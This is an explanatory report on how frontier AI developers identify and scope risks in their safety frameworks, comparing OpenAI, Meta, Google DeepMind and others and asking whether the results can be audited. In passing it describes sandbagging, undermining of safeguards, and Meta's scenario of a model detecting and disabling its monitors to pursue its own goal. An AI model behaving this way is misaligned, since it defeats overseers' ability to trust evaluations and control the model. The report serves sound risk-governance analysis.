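# How frontier AI developers identify risks in their safety frameworks, and whether the result can be audited

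## What a safety framework, a risk standard and an audit are

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it finds, assesses and manages the severe risks its frontier models could create. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and "developers" in this report means the companies that train them. The risks include a small group using a model to help make a biological weapon, or an automated attack on a country's power supply. Developers published the first frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and legislators in California and the European Union have since turned parts of the practice into legal duties. As in other industries, this raises the question of whether an outsider can check the work, and against what criteria.

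Suppose a standard requires an organisation to identify the risks of its AI system but prescribes no method. One developer brings in biologists and security engineers for a month to work out how an attacker could use the model. At another, two employees spend an afternoon copying competitors' risk headings. Both developers produce a dated list signed by a manager. An auditor then has to decide whether each developer identified its risks properly, and the second can argue that it did identify some risks and that the standard requires no more. Whether the auditor has grounds to fail it depends on what "identify", "risk" and "audit" mean, and all three have more exact definitions than everyday use suggests.

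### Where safety frameworks came from

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the policy worked as an if-then rule: Anthropic defined levels of model ability, attached safeguards to each, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Levels that trigger safeguards in this way are called capability thresholds, and most later frameworks have them.

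OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is dated 17 May 2024, four days before the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced a wider agreement at the AI summit in Seoul.

That agreement, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names sixteen companies that committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They made eight numbered promises, all voluntary. The companies would assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model at all. They would also explain what part, if any, outsiders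 play in checking that they keep to the framework. Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

The Seoul text is fairly demanding about thresholds but contains much less about risk identification. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of situations they would find intolerable, and define thresholds so that someone can tell whether a model has breached one. For risk identification, companies are to identify risks "effectively" and take account of best practice, standards and science on the subject as these emerge. In the opening part of the text, they also commit to red-teaming for severe and novel threats, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses. But the text does not specify how thorough a search for risks has to be.

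### Which developers have one now

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea, G42 of Abu Dhabi, and Magic, a small company that builds coding models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

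The twelve documents go by the same name but differ in what they cover. By METR's count, all twelve describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine contain capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development.

Several of the largest developers have changed their safety frameworks in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 on 24 February and has amended it four times since, most recently on 8 July. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations used to rest on fixed safety levels, but Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not cause the harm in question. It concedes that developers may hold very different views of what good risk assessment is, and suggests that auditors or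 standards bodies could review the arguments until regulators do. This makes auditing harder in one respect, because an auditor has to judge how strong an argument is rather than check whether a listed safeguard is in place.

Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, announcing the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April, adding a new kind of capability level in some domains.

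OpenAI now has two documents. It still treats the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation, and it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026 to show how its practices line up with the Californian law and the European code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Safety cases may be part of what comes next. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes them as something the company is building towards. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*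 (2026) lists them among the processes the company has introduced.

The revised documents are fuller, but an outsider can't necessarily check them. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades AI companies, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with more complete frameworks but says some still lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of this activity remains voluntary outside the few jurisdictions that have begun to legislate.

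### The steps of risk management

Other industries had a vocabulary for risk management long before AI developers began doing it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a general guide to managing risk, ISO 31000, and a companion list of definitions, ISO 31073. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the guide's order of steps to survey what remains unsolved for AI. A school kitchen that cooks lunch for 300 children can illustrate each step.

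**Scope and criteria.** The kitchen decides what the exercise covers (its scope) and how much risk it will accept (its risk criteria). The scope might include everything its own cooks prepare but exclude packed lunches from home. One criterion might be that no child with a known allergy should ever receive the food that triggers it.

**Risk identification** means finding, recognising and describing risks. A full description covers the source of the risk, the event, its causes and its possible consequences. For example, when cooks fry satay skewers and chips in the same oil, the source is peanuts, the event is peanut residue getting into a portion of chips, the cause is the shared oil, and a possible consequence is that an allergic child stops breathing.

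**Risk analysis** means working out how likely the event is and how bad its consequences would be, given the precautions already in place. If four of the children have a peanut allergy and satay is on the menu every other Tuesday, a serious reaction during the school year is a realistic possibility and could be fatal.

**Risk evaluation** compares that result with the criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The kitchen ruled out any such exposure at the start, so the risk is unacceptable. People in AI also use "evaluation" to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Such a model evaluation provides evidence for the earlier analysis step.

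**Risk treatment** changes the risk. The kitchen can buy another fryer or drop satay from the menu. Any remaining danger, such as traces of peanut in a bought-in sauce, is the residual risk, which the kitchen also has to evaluate. ISO 31000 also counts insurance and an informed decision to accept the risk as treatment. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the narrower word "mitigation" because transferring or accepting a risk does not itself reduce the harm.

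Alongside these steps, the kitchen staff keep records, consult the people affected and periodically review their decisions. One record, the risk register, lists the risks they identified and, ideally, the scope, assumptions and methods they used to find them.

Suppose nobody thinks of the shared oil. Even if the staff analyse burns, slippery floors and undercooked chicken perfectly, the allergic children are no safer. An auditor can find a mistake in the analysis by, for example, recalculating a figure, but the written analysis won't show that a risk was missed. To notice the omission, the auditor must either know a lot about kitchens or ask how the staff looked for risks, and asking helps only if they used a method.

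Safety frameworks follow roughly the same steps as ISO 31000, with one change of order. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, puts risk identification before thresholds, whereas ISO 31000 puts the criteria first. The change is understandable, because a developer can hardly write a threshold for help with biological weapons before it has decided to worry about biological weapons. But it makes omissions worse, since a risk the developer overlooks will also get no threshold and probably no model evaluation. In METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks, risk identification is not among the nine common elements. It comes in only through the threat models behind the thresholds, which describe how a model could lead to catastrophe. Google DeepMind (2025) is closer to the ISO wording and describes an assessment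 with systematic risk identification, an analysis of capabilities and an explicit decision about acceptability.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those the organisation sets itself. For the company that runs the school kitchen, the possibility of losing the contract after a poor inspection and the possibility that fish gets cheaper are both risks in this sense.

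Safety standards define risk differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission for committees that draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, does the same. Harm here means chiefly injury to people, so a change in the price of fish or the loss of a catering contract would not count, but a child's allergic reaction would. Probability and severity need not be multiplied. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person give the same product, yet few people would treat them alike.

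The choice of definition affects what an auditor can object to. If a developer filled its risk register with lawsuits, lost customers and delayed launches, every entry would count as a risk under ISO 31000, but almost none would under Guide 51. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of steps from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority for content, arguing that it suits work whose main purpose is to protect life.

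The Guide 51 definition is hard to apply because it requires a probability, and nobody has a record of past cases from which to work out how often a new model will help someone cause a disaster. Developers have therefore mostly used capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, for instance, is that the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It includes no estimate of how many people would try or how many would succeed. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the threshold for weapons of this kind refers to additional expected harm, at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. It is closer than a capability threshold to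 what the safety standards mean by risk, but also harder to measure.

### Standards, audits and certificates

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible, which procedures exist, what records staff keep and how often managers review them. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI. A product safety standard sets requirements meant to make a particular kind of product safe. For the school kitchen, a management-system standard might require a written allergen procedure and a named person in charge of it, while a product safety standard might require the fryer to switch itself off before the oil catches fire. A kitchen with a bad allergen procedure can still meet the management-system standard if the standard does not specify what a good one contains.

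An audit is a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging it against stated criteria. Auditors call criteria "suitable" when they are precise enough that competent auditors would judge the same evidence in much the same way. A review that Anthropic made of its own conduct in 2024 shows why this matters, although it was internal and so not an independent audit. The policy then in force required evaluations every three months, and the review found that the latest round had finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Any reviewer who had the dates would have found the same. The review also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result, but another reviewer could reasonably have taken a harsher view. The three-month interval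 is clearly a suitable criterion, whereas "identify your risks", with nothing added, may be too vague to be one.

Certification is an outside body's written statement that a product or management system conforms to a standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a developer's management system but none of its models. Accreditation is a statement by an authoritative body, usually a national one such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, that the certifier is competent and impartial. Competence helps where a criterion calls for judgement, since an auditor who understands biological weapons or computer security is more likely to notice that something is missing from a list of risks. But a certification auditor has to record any failure against a specific requirement, and even a very good auditor has little to cite if the standard only requires the developer to identify risks.

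## How developers choose which risks to cover

Most safety frameworks start from a short list of risks, and the lists are similar. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers were converging on three areas by June 2025: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Autonomous behaviour includes loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also includes automated AI research, where models speed up AI development so much that developers and regulators can't keep up. Every Forum member at the time covered at least two of the three. Google DeepMind has since added manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change what people believe and do.

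Whether a risk is on the list affects how the developer handles it. OpenAI calls the risks on its main list Tracked Categories. For each one, it measures the relevant capability before every deployment its Preparedness Framework covers, and it prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI may still handle an unlisted risk under another policy, but it has made no public promise about what it will do or when.

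### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI is one of the few developers to publish the tests a risk has to pass. They date from the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is rewriting but was still applying on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the company's Astra model as having reached the highest threshold for cyberattack. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is all of the following:

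- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm. The path doesn't have to be likely. A model that coaches a beginner through growing a pathogen passes. A general worry that AI will make the world more dangerous does not pass until someone works out how.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or borrow model evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm. Help with laboratory work passes, because testers can ask a model to solve the problems that a weapon-maker would run into. A harm that depends mainly on how millions of people react is much harder to fit.
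- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks in winter could pass, whereas a wave of fraud that costs pensioners five billion dollars would not.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI, at that scale, by that kind of actor or at that cost. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline. States have made nerve agents for decades, but an untrained person making one would be net new. Spam email would not be.
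- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. The release of a contagious pathogen passes. A slow decline in how well schoolchildren write probably doesn't, since schools could notice and correct it.

OpenAI currently tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Risks that don't meet every criterion for tracking but could still cause or contribute to severe harm may become Research Categories. For these, OpenAI promises to work on threat models and evaluations and, where feasible, to share summaries of its findings, but it sets no capability thresholds.

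The five tests can only sort risks that somebody has already proposed. OpenAI says the proposals come from its own research and, where appropriate, from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government.

### Meta's version and the Forum's

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with informing its criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) singles out the two companies for having published any criteria. Meta's framework, which it replaced in April 2026, used a different baseline for "net new" from OpenAI's. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta considered whether a model let people do something they could not already do with existing tools, including other frontier models.

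Suppose a competitor releases a model that can guide an untrained person to a working nerve agent, and a month later a second developer finds that its own model can do the same. The outcome is still net new if the baseline is the tools of 2021. If the baseline includes the competitor's model, the outcome is already possible and the second developer's model adds little. A risk could therefore drop out of scope because another developer carelessly released a model that poses it. The choice of baseline also affects decisions about releasing a model, where it is known as the problem of marginal risk.

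The Forum's report describes four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework: heightened marginal risk compared with existing tools, potential for severe and large-scale harm, a credible path to that harm, and a chance that the effects are instantaneous or irreversible. The report states that a credible risk can be unlikely, but warns developers against becoming too speculative. These features correspond closely to four of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's remaining test, that a risk be "measurable", has no counterpart in the report and probably keeps the most risks off OpenAI's list.

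### Manipulation under OpenAI's tests

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four main risk categories, with its own scale from low to critical. The April 2025 version removed that category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the revision as a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most.

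OpenAI says in the framework that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria and that many of them need solutions at the level of society, but it doesn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. OpenAI still prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it still investigates influence operations.

In a hypothetical case, a group that opposes vaccination uses a model to hold long private conversations with two million parents and talks many of them out of vaccinating their children against measles.

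The risk is plausible because it is easy to describe how fewer vaccinated children could lead to an outbreak and then to deaths. It could also be severe if the outbreak spread through several countries and thousands of children became gravely ill. A campaign to swing an election would be harder to classify as severe, since an election can go wrong without anyone dying and there is no accepted way to put a price on the harm.

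The risk is probably also net new, because OpenAI's test takes scale, actor and cost into account. People spread rumours about vaccines long before 2021, but a small group could not have held two million individual conversations then.

The case has trouble meeting OpenAI's "measurable" criterion. Researchers can ask volunteers to talk to a model and record how many change their minds, but OpenAI requires the result to track the potential for severe harm. That potential also depends on how many parents the group reaches, whether they act on their new opinion and how quickly health services respond. A model could do well in the experiment and cause no outbreak, or do only moderately well and cause a large one because many people used it.

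The case may also fail the last test, which is whether the harm is irremediable. The damage would build up over months, and health authorities could respond with catch-up clinics and a campaign of their own. But these measures would not help children who had already died, so someone who read "irremediable" strictly might decide that the case passes.

On this reading, the vaccine campaign fails one criterion fairly clearly and another arguably, and the election campaign may not meet the one on severity either. Another careful reader could reach a different result on two or three of the five criteria. That is a problem for an auditor, who can confirm that OpenAI published its criteria but can't check how it applied them to persuasion, because OpenAI published only its conclusion.

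### How manipulation came back

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The threshold covers changes that happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and that could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm at severe scale.

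The vaccine campaign could well meet that description, which doesn't require the harm to happen quickly or be impossible to remedy. Google DeepMind based the threshold on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people, and said it would keep investing in understanding and measuring the risk. Both companies therefore accept that measurement is immature, but OpenAI requires a good evaluation before it adds a risk to its main list, while Google DeepMind added this risk with some of the measurement still to be done.

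Google DeepMind defines its thresholds with words such as "substantially" and "high stakes", which leave a lot to the judgment of whoever runs the assessment. This can make it hard to tell when a model has reached a threshold, which limits the threshold's usefulness. But the company's own framework now requires it to make that assessment, and an outsider can reasonably ask to see it. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

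OpenAI reintroduced manipulation as a risk category in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for Californian and European rules. The framework covers four categories: cyberattack, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. Its definition of risk is also broader than the Preparedness Framework's. It includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses in the Preparedness Framework. Fraud causing $5 billion in losses might now qualify if it counted as a single incident.

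OpenAI covers manipulation in less detail than the other three categories. For those three, it sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, and says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm. Manipulation has no table of tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring a model after release may address these risks better than testing it beforehand.

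That may be right, given how much the harm depends on how people use a model. It also means that OpenAI now has two current lists of risks, only one of which includes manipulation. An auditor would need to know which document the audit covered before deciding whether the company had left out a risk.

### What "measurable" keeps out

Measurable risks make thresholds workable, and they are easier to audit because the developer will have test results to show.

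How hard a risk is to measure has little to do with how dangerous it is. If a school kitchen listed only the hazards it could check with a thermometer, it would include undercooked chicken but miss peanut residue in the frying oil. The staff could then show an inspector a full set of temperature readings while children with peanut allergies remained at risk.

OpenAI's handling of nuclear weapons comes close to this. The April 2025 revision moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the main list to the Research Categories, on the grounds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI also points out that building a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model can't supply. These are fair points about likelihood, but a nuclear weapon could plainly do enough damage to pass OpenAI's test for severity. OpenAI expects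 nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones and prioritises research on them for that reason. Nuclear risks still have no threshold of their own, partly because OpenAI can't access the evidence.

Another awkward case is sandbagging, when a model performs differently in a safety test from how it would in real use, for example by hiding an ability. OpenAI lists it as a Research Category, together with the undermining of safeguards. Sandbagging is one of the hardest abilities to measure, and a model that does it well could also make the results of every other test wrong, including those for biology and cyberattack. OpenAI plans to find testing methods that overcome sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. That seems sensible, and it shows that a developer can act on a risk it can't measure properly.

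Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere's framework leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that act autonomously or copy themselves. Cohere says that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", and often lack clear threat models or developed empirical methods. Cohere at least explains why it left these risks out, which most frameworks don't do. But weak studies can't establish that a risk is small enough to ignore, just as they can't establish that it is large. If every developer waited for a mature literature before adding a risk, the companies with the best access to the models would have less reason to help produce that literature.

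The Research Categories partly address this by formally including unmeasured risks in OpenAI's framework and committing the company to work on them. An auditor could check whether OpenAI is doing this work, but without a deadline or threshold, it would be hard to say that OpenAI had done too little.

### Risks without an owner

In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a paper published in the newsletter Future of Being Human in 2026, the risk researcher Andrew Maynard argues that what happened to persuasion is part of a pattern. He compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta issued between 2023 and 2026. He finds four filters that determine which risks companies tend to include when they write their own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. An "orphan risk" is one that matters to society but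 that no framework properly addresses. The "safety differential" is his term for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and the ones regulators select for it.

Persuasion illustrates Maynard's argument well because the documents are dated. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, then covered much of the same risk again in May 2026. Maynard thinks this happened because regulators in California and the European Union had begun to influence the list. He sees little evidence that the risk suddenly became more probable between those dates.

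The timing supports Maynard's argument, but OpenAI's newer document uses a much lower bar for severity, so we would expect a longer list even if the company applied its definitions with perfect consistency. Google DeepMind also added manipulation to its own framework, so companies do sometimes cover less tractable risks. Maynard allows for this, since he claims only that most self-chosen frameworks omit such risks. His paper is a preprint, which he rewrote from a draft he had produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he compares.

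He includes auditability among the filters, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants stricter audits. If auditors penalise vague entries but have no grounds to penalise missing ones, a developer's safest course is to delete any risk it can't describe precisely. The framework could then become easier to audit but cover fewer risks.

A list written for a different purpose gives some idea of what the developers' lists leave out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly for governments, companies and international organisations, divides the risks into five areas: misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structural risks; and catastrophic and existential risks. It finds that the first three already cause considerable harm, while social and structural effects are building gradually in areas such as employment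 and education. The conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

Gradual effects on jobs and schools would be very unlikely to pass OpenAI's last test, however large they became. Risks to information integrity would do little better, for the same reasons that ruled out the vaccine campaign. The World Internet Conference recommends treating the five areas differently, with capability thresholds set in advance only for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, and sustained monitoring for harms that accumulate slowly. This is close to the developers' own argument.

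### The developers' case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping the list of risks short. Many developers already have broader policies for ordinary risks, and a safety framework adds scrutiny for the few risks that ordinary methods may not handle. If a harm is irreversible, a company can't release the model, watch what happens and fix the problem afterwards. It may have to hold back a release or stop development, and it could hardly do so for every risk that anybody raises. A short list also lets a company focus on the risks that could do the most damage.

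The Forum adds that countries broadly agree about these risks, while views on other AI harms may vary by culture. It also notes that nuclear energy, finance and national security already separate manageable risks from those needing exceptional precautions. For example, the United Kingdom's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

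The case for reserving the strictest treatment for the most severe risks is persuasive. A developer that promised to halt development over biased job adverts as readily as over nerve agents would probably end up halting it for neither. But this doesn't justify examining only a few risks in the first place, or leaving out of the framework the ones that were considered and set aside.

The British register includes risks below its catastrophic class, so a reader who thinks the government has underrated a risk can find the entry and argue with it. A safety framework that contains only the top class usually has no such entry, so the reader can't tell whether the developer considered a missing risk and had a good reason to leave it out, or never thought of it.

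Developers could fix this without lengthening their lists by publishing the risks they considered but rejected, and the criterion each one failed. OpenAI has done part of this for nuclear weapons, and its explanation is specific enough for an outsider to dispute.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to grade the frameworks' contents. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, and scored all twelve frameworks published under the Seoul commitments against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. They come from a proposal that Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, wrote with others, adapting practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

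Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% if it treats it partially with few details, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% require substantial to exemplary detail. Firm promises score better than phrases such as "we may consider".

| Developer | Overall | Risk identification |
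|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **16%** |

These are low marks, but the study measured the frameworks against a benchmark its authors call aspirational. It may be more informative to compare them with the best that developers have already achieved. A company that matched the highest score any developer earned on each criterion would reach 54% overall and 47% for risk identification. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices, but they would still earn less than half the marks for identifying risks.

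The scores measure only what the frameworks say, so a developer with careful internal procedures can score badly if its framework is short, and a developer can score well on detailed promises that it breaks. The study gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also don't measure whether a process is any good, so a developer can earn marks for a threshold that is far too high to catch anything.

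Some of the documents are also out of date. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, so its results don't cover the 2026 rewrite. Meta has since replaced its framework. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third, a possible conflict of interest that the study discloses.

### Two ratings of the same company

Another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5%, compared with SaferAI's 21%. Both gave Google DeepMind 20%, so a difference in overall strictness can't explain the gap. SaferAI ranks Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute rank it lower.

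Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater counts. They looked only at explicit commitments in the frameworks, while the other raters also considered safety research and model cards. Meta's framework was more explicit about how it models risks and monitors a model after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording, such as making updates "if deemed necessary".

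This explanation is reasonable. The raters used different criteria and evidence, so their disagreement is only weak evidence about whether frameworks can be audited. A better test would give SaferAI's 65 criteria and the same twelve documents to a second team that had never seen the scores.

The study's procedure falls short of that. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed the results, and the team revised the scores until disagreements were minimal. Colleagues can often settle a disagreement by discussing it, but that doesn't show that independent evaluators would have given the same scores. The team accepts that reasonable evaluators might differ over whether a passage is "partially" or "moderately" adequate. It publishes a quotation and a reason for every score, so readers can check each one.

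### Where risk identification scored worst

In risk identification, developers score highest for naming known risks and lowest where they would have to look or explain beyond their own lists. Nine of the twelve developers cover two to four domains. OpenAI scored 63% for naming known risks and Google DeepMind 43%, although only Google DeepMind covered all four domains that SaferAI suggests: cyberattack, CBRN, manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI earned credit for breaking autonomy down into specific risks such as sandbagging and self-replication, so its Research Categories helped its score even though they have no thresholds.

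Explanations for leaving risks out are much rarer. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't explain why the excluded categories fail to meet them, as the persuasion example suggests. This may be the most useful gap to close for auditors, who can assess a stated reason much more easily than they can prove that a company should have thought of a missing risk.

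For risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a risk could lead to harm, Meta scored highest at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%. The rest scored between 4% and 29%. Meta matched each catastrophic outcome to a threat scenario, such as an automated attack that breaks into a well-defended company network from start to finish. xAI set out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.

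No developer published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Cohere, which ranked last overall, had the clearest process for prioritizing risks, and rated the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high. Nvidia had a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but didn't appear to connect it to any particular scenario.

The twelve developers scored lowest on finding risks that no one has listed yet, each receiving between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for emerging ones, but none of the twelve described a process for discovering new categories of risk.

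## How developers build threat scenarios and search for new risks

A risk category such as "cybersecurity" is too broad to test, so a developer must first work out who might do what with a model and which part of the task the model would make easier. This work, called threat modelling, produces threat scenarios. Each scenario describes the steps that lead from an actor or a failure, through something the model can do, to a harm. The developer chooses its tests based on these scenarios, so the tests will probably miss any step that the scenarios leave out.

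### From a harm to a test

Developers usually work backwards from the harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), threat modelling for cyberattacks typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure. Companies can find these by studying past disasters, and the Forum cites the Morris Worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, malware that paralysed companies around the world in 2017. The developer also writes down its assumptions about what tools, skills and resources an attack takes, whether the attacker is a beginner or an experienced group, what the attacker wants, and which vulnerabilities are in scope.

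Meta publishes more of the result than most developers. Its April 2026 framework contains tables that match each catastrophic outcome to threat scenarios and to the capabilities that would enable them. Two of its entries, split into five steps, look roughly like this:

| Step | Break-in at a company | Loss of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A cyberattack causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | People lose the ability to monitor a model in operation |
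| Actor or failure | A human attacker | The model disables or corrupts its monitors |
| Steps to the harm | Getting into the network, finding sensitive data, gaining wider access, then stealing the data or demanding a ransom | The model notices the monitoring, interferes with it, and pursues its own objective |
| Where the model helps | The attack takes much less time or money than it would without frontier AI | The model carries out every step itself |
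| Capability to test for | Running an intrusion from start to finish, or mapping a complex network faster than a professional | Recognising a monitoring system and interfering with it |

In the break-in scenario, Meta assumes that the target has security practices typical of its kind. The test result depends heavily on this assumption, because even a weak model might break into a company with no security, and a model that failed against a military network could still be able to break into most ordinary businesses.

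The hardest step is probably working out where the model would help. Criminals already break into companies, so the developer has to find out what limits their attacks. Meta and xAI both call this limit a bottleneck. For example, a model that maps a network in an hour instead of a week might let one gang attack many more companies, but better ransom notes would change little if the notes weren't limiting the attacks.

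Meta has also lowered how much a model must help an attacker to meet its risk thresholds. Meta's earlier *Frontier AI Framework* based them on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the attacker couldn't carry it out without the model. Meta now mostly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute", which includes making a familiar crime much easier. It also now compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a competitor's careless release should no longer lead Meta to drop a risk.

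The loss-of-oversight scenario is less complete. Meta thinks that many of the harms that could follow from losing control of a model aren't reasonably foreseeable, so it starts from the failure of a control mechanism and assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow. Meta can test for that failure today, but the scenario doesn't explain how a disabled monitor would lead to anyone getting hurt. Without that explanation, nobody can estimate how likely or severe the harm would be.

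Meta also withholds the detailed steps within each scenario while it works out how to balance transparency with security. The security concern is reasonable, since a full account of how to attack a hospital's network would help attackers. But without the steps, readers of the published table can see that Meta has a scenario and can't judge whether the steps are right.

### What the other developers publish

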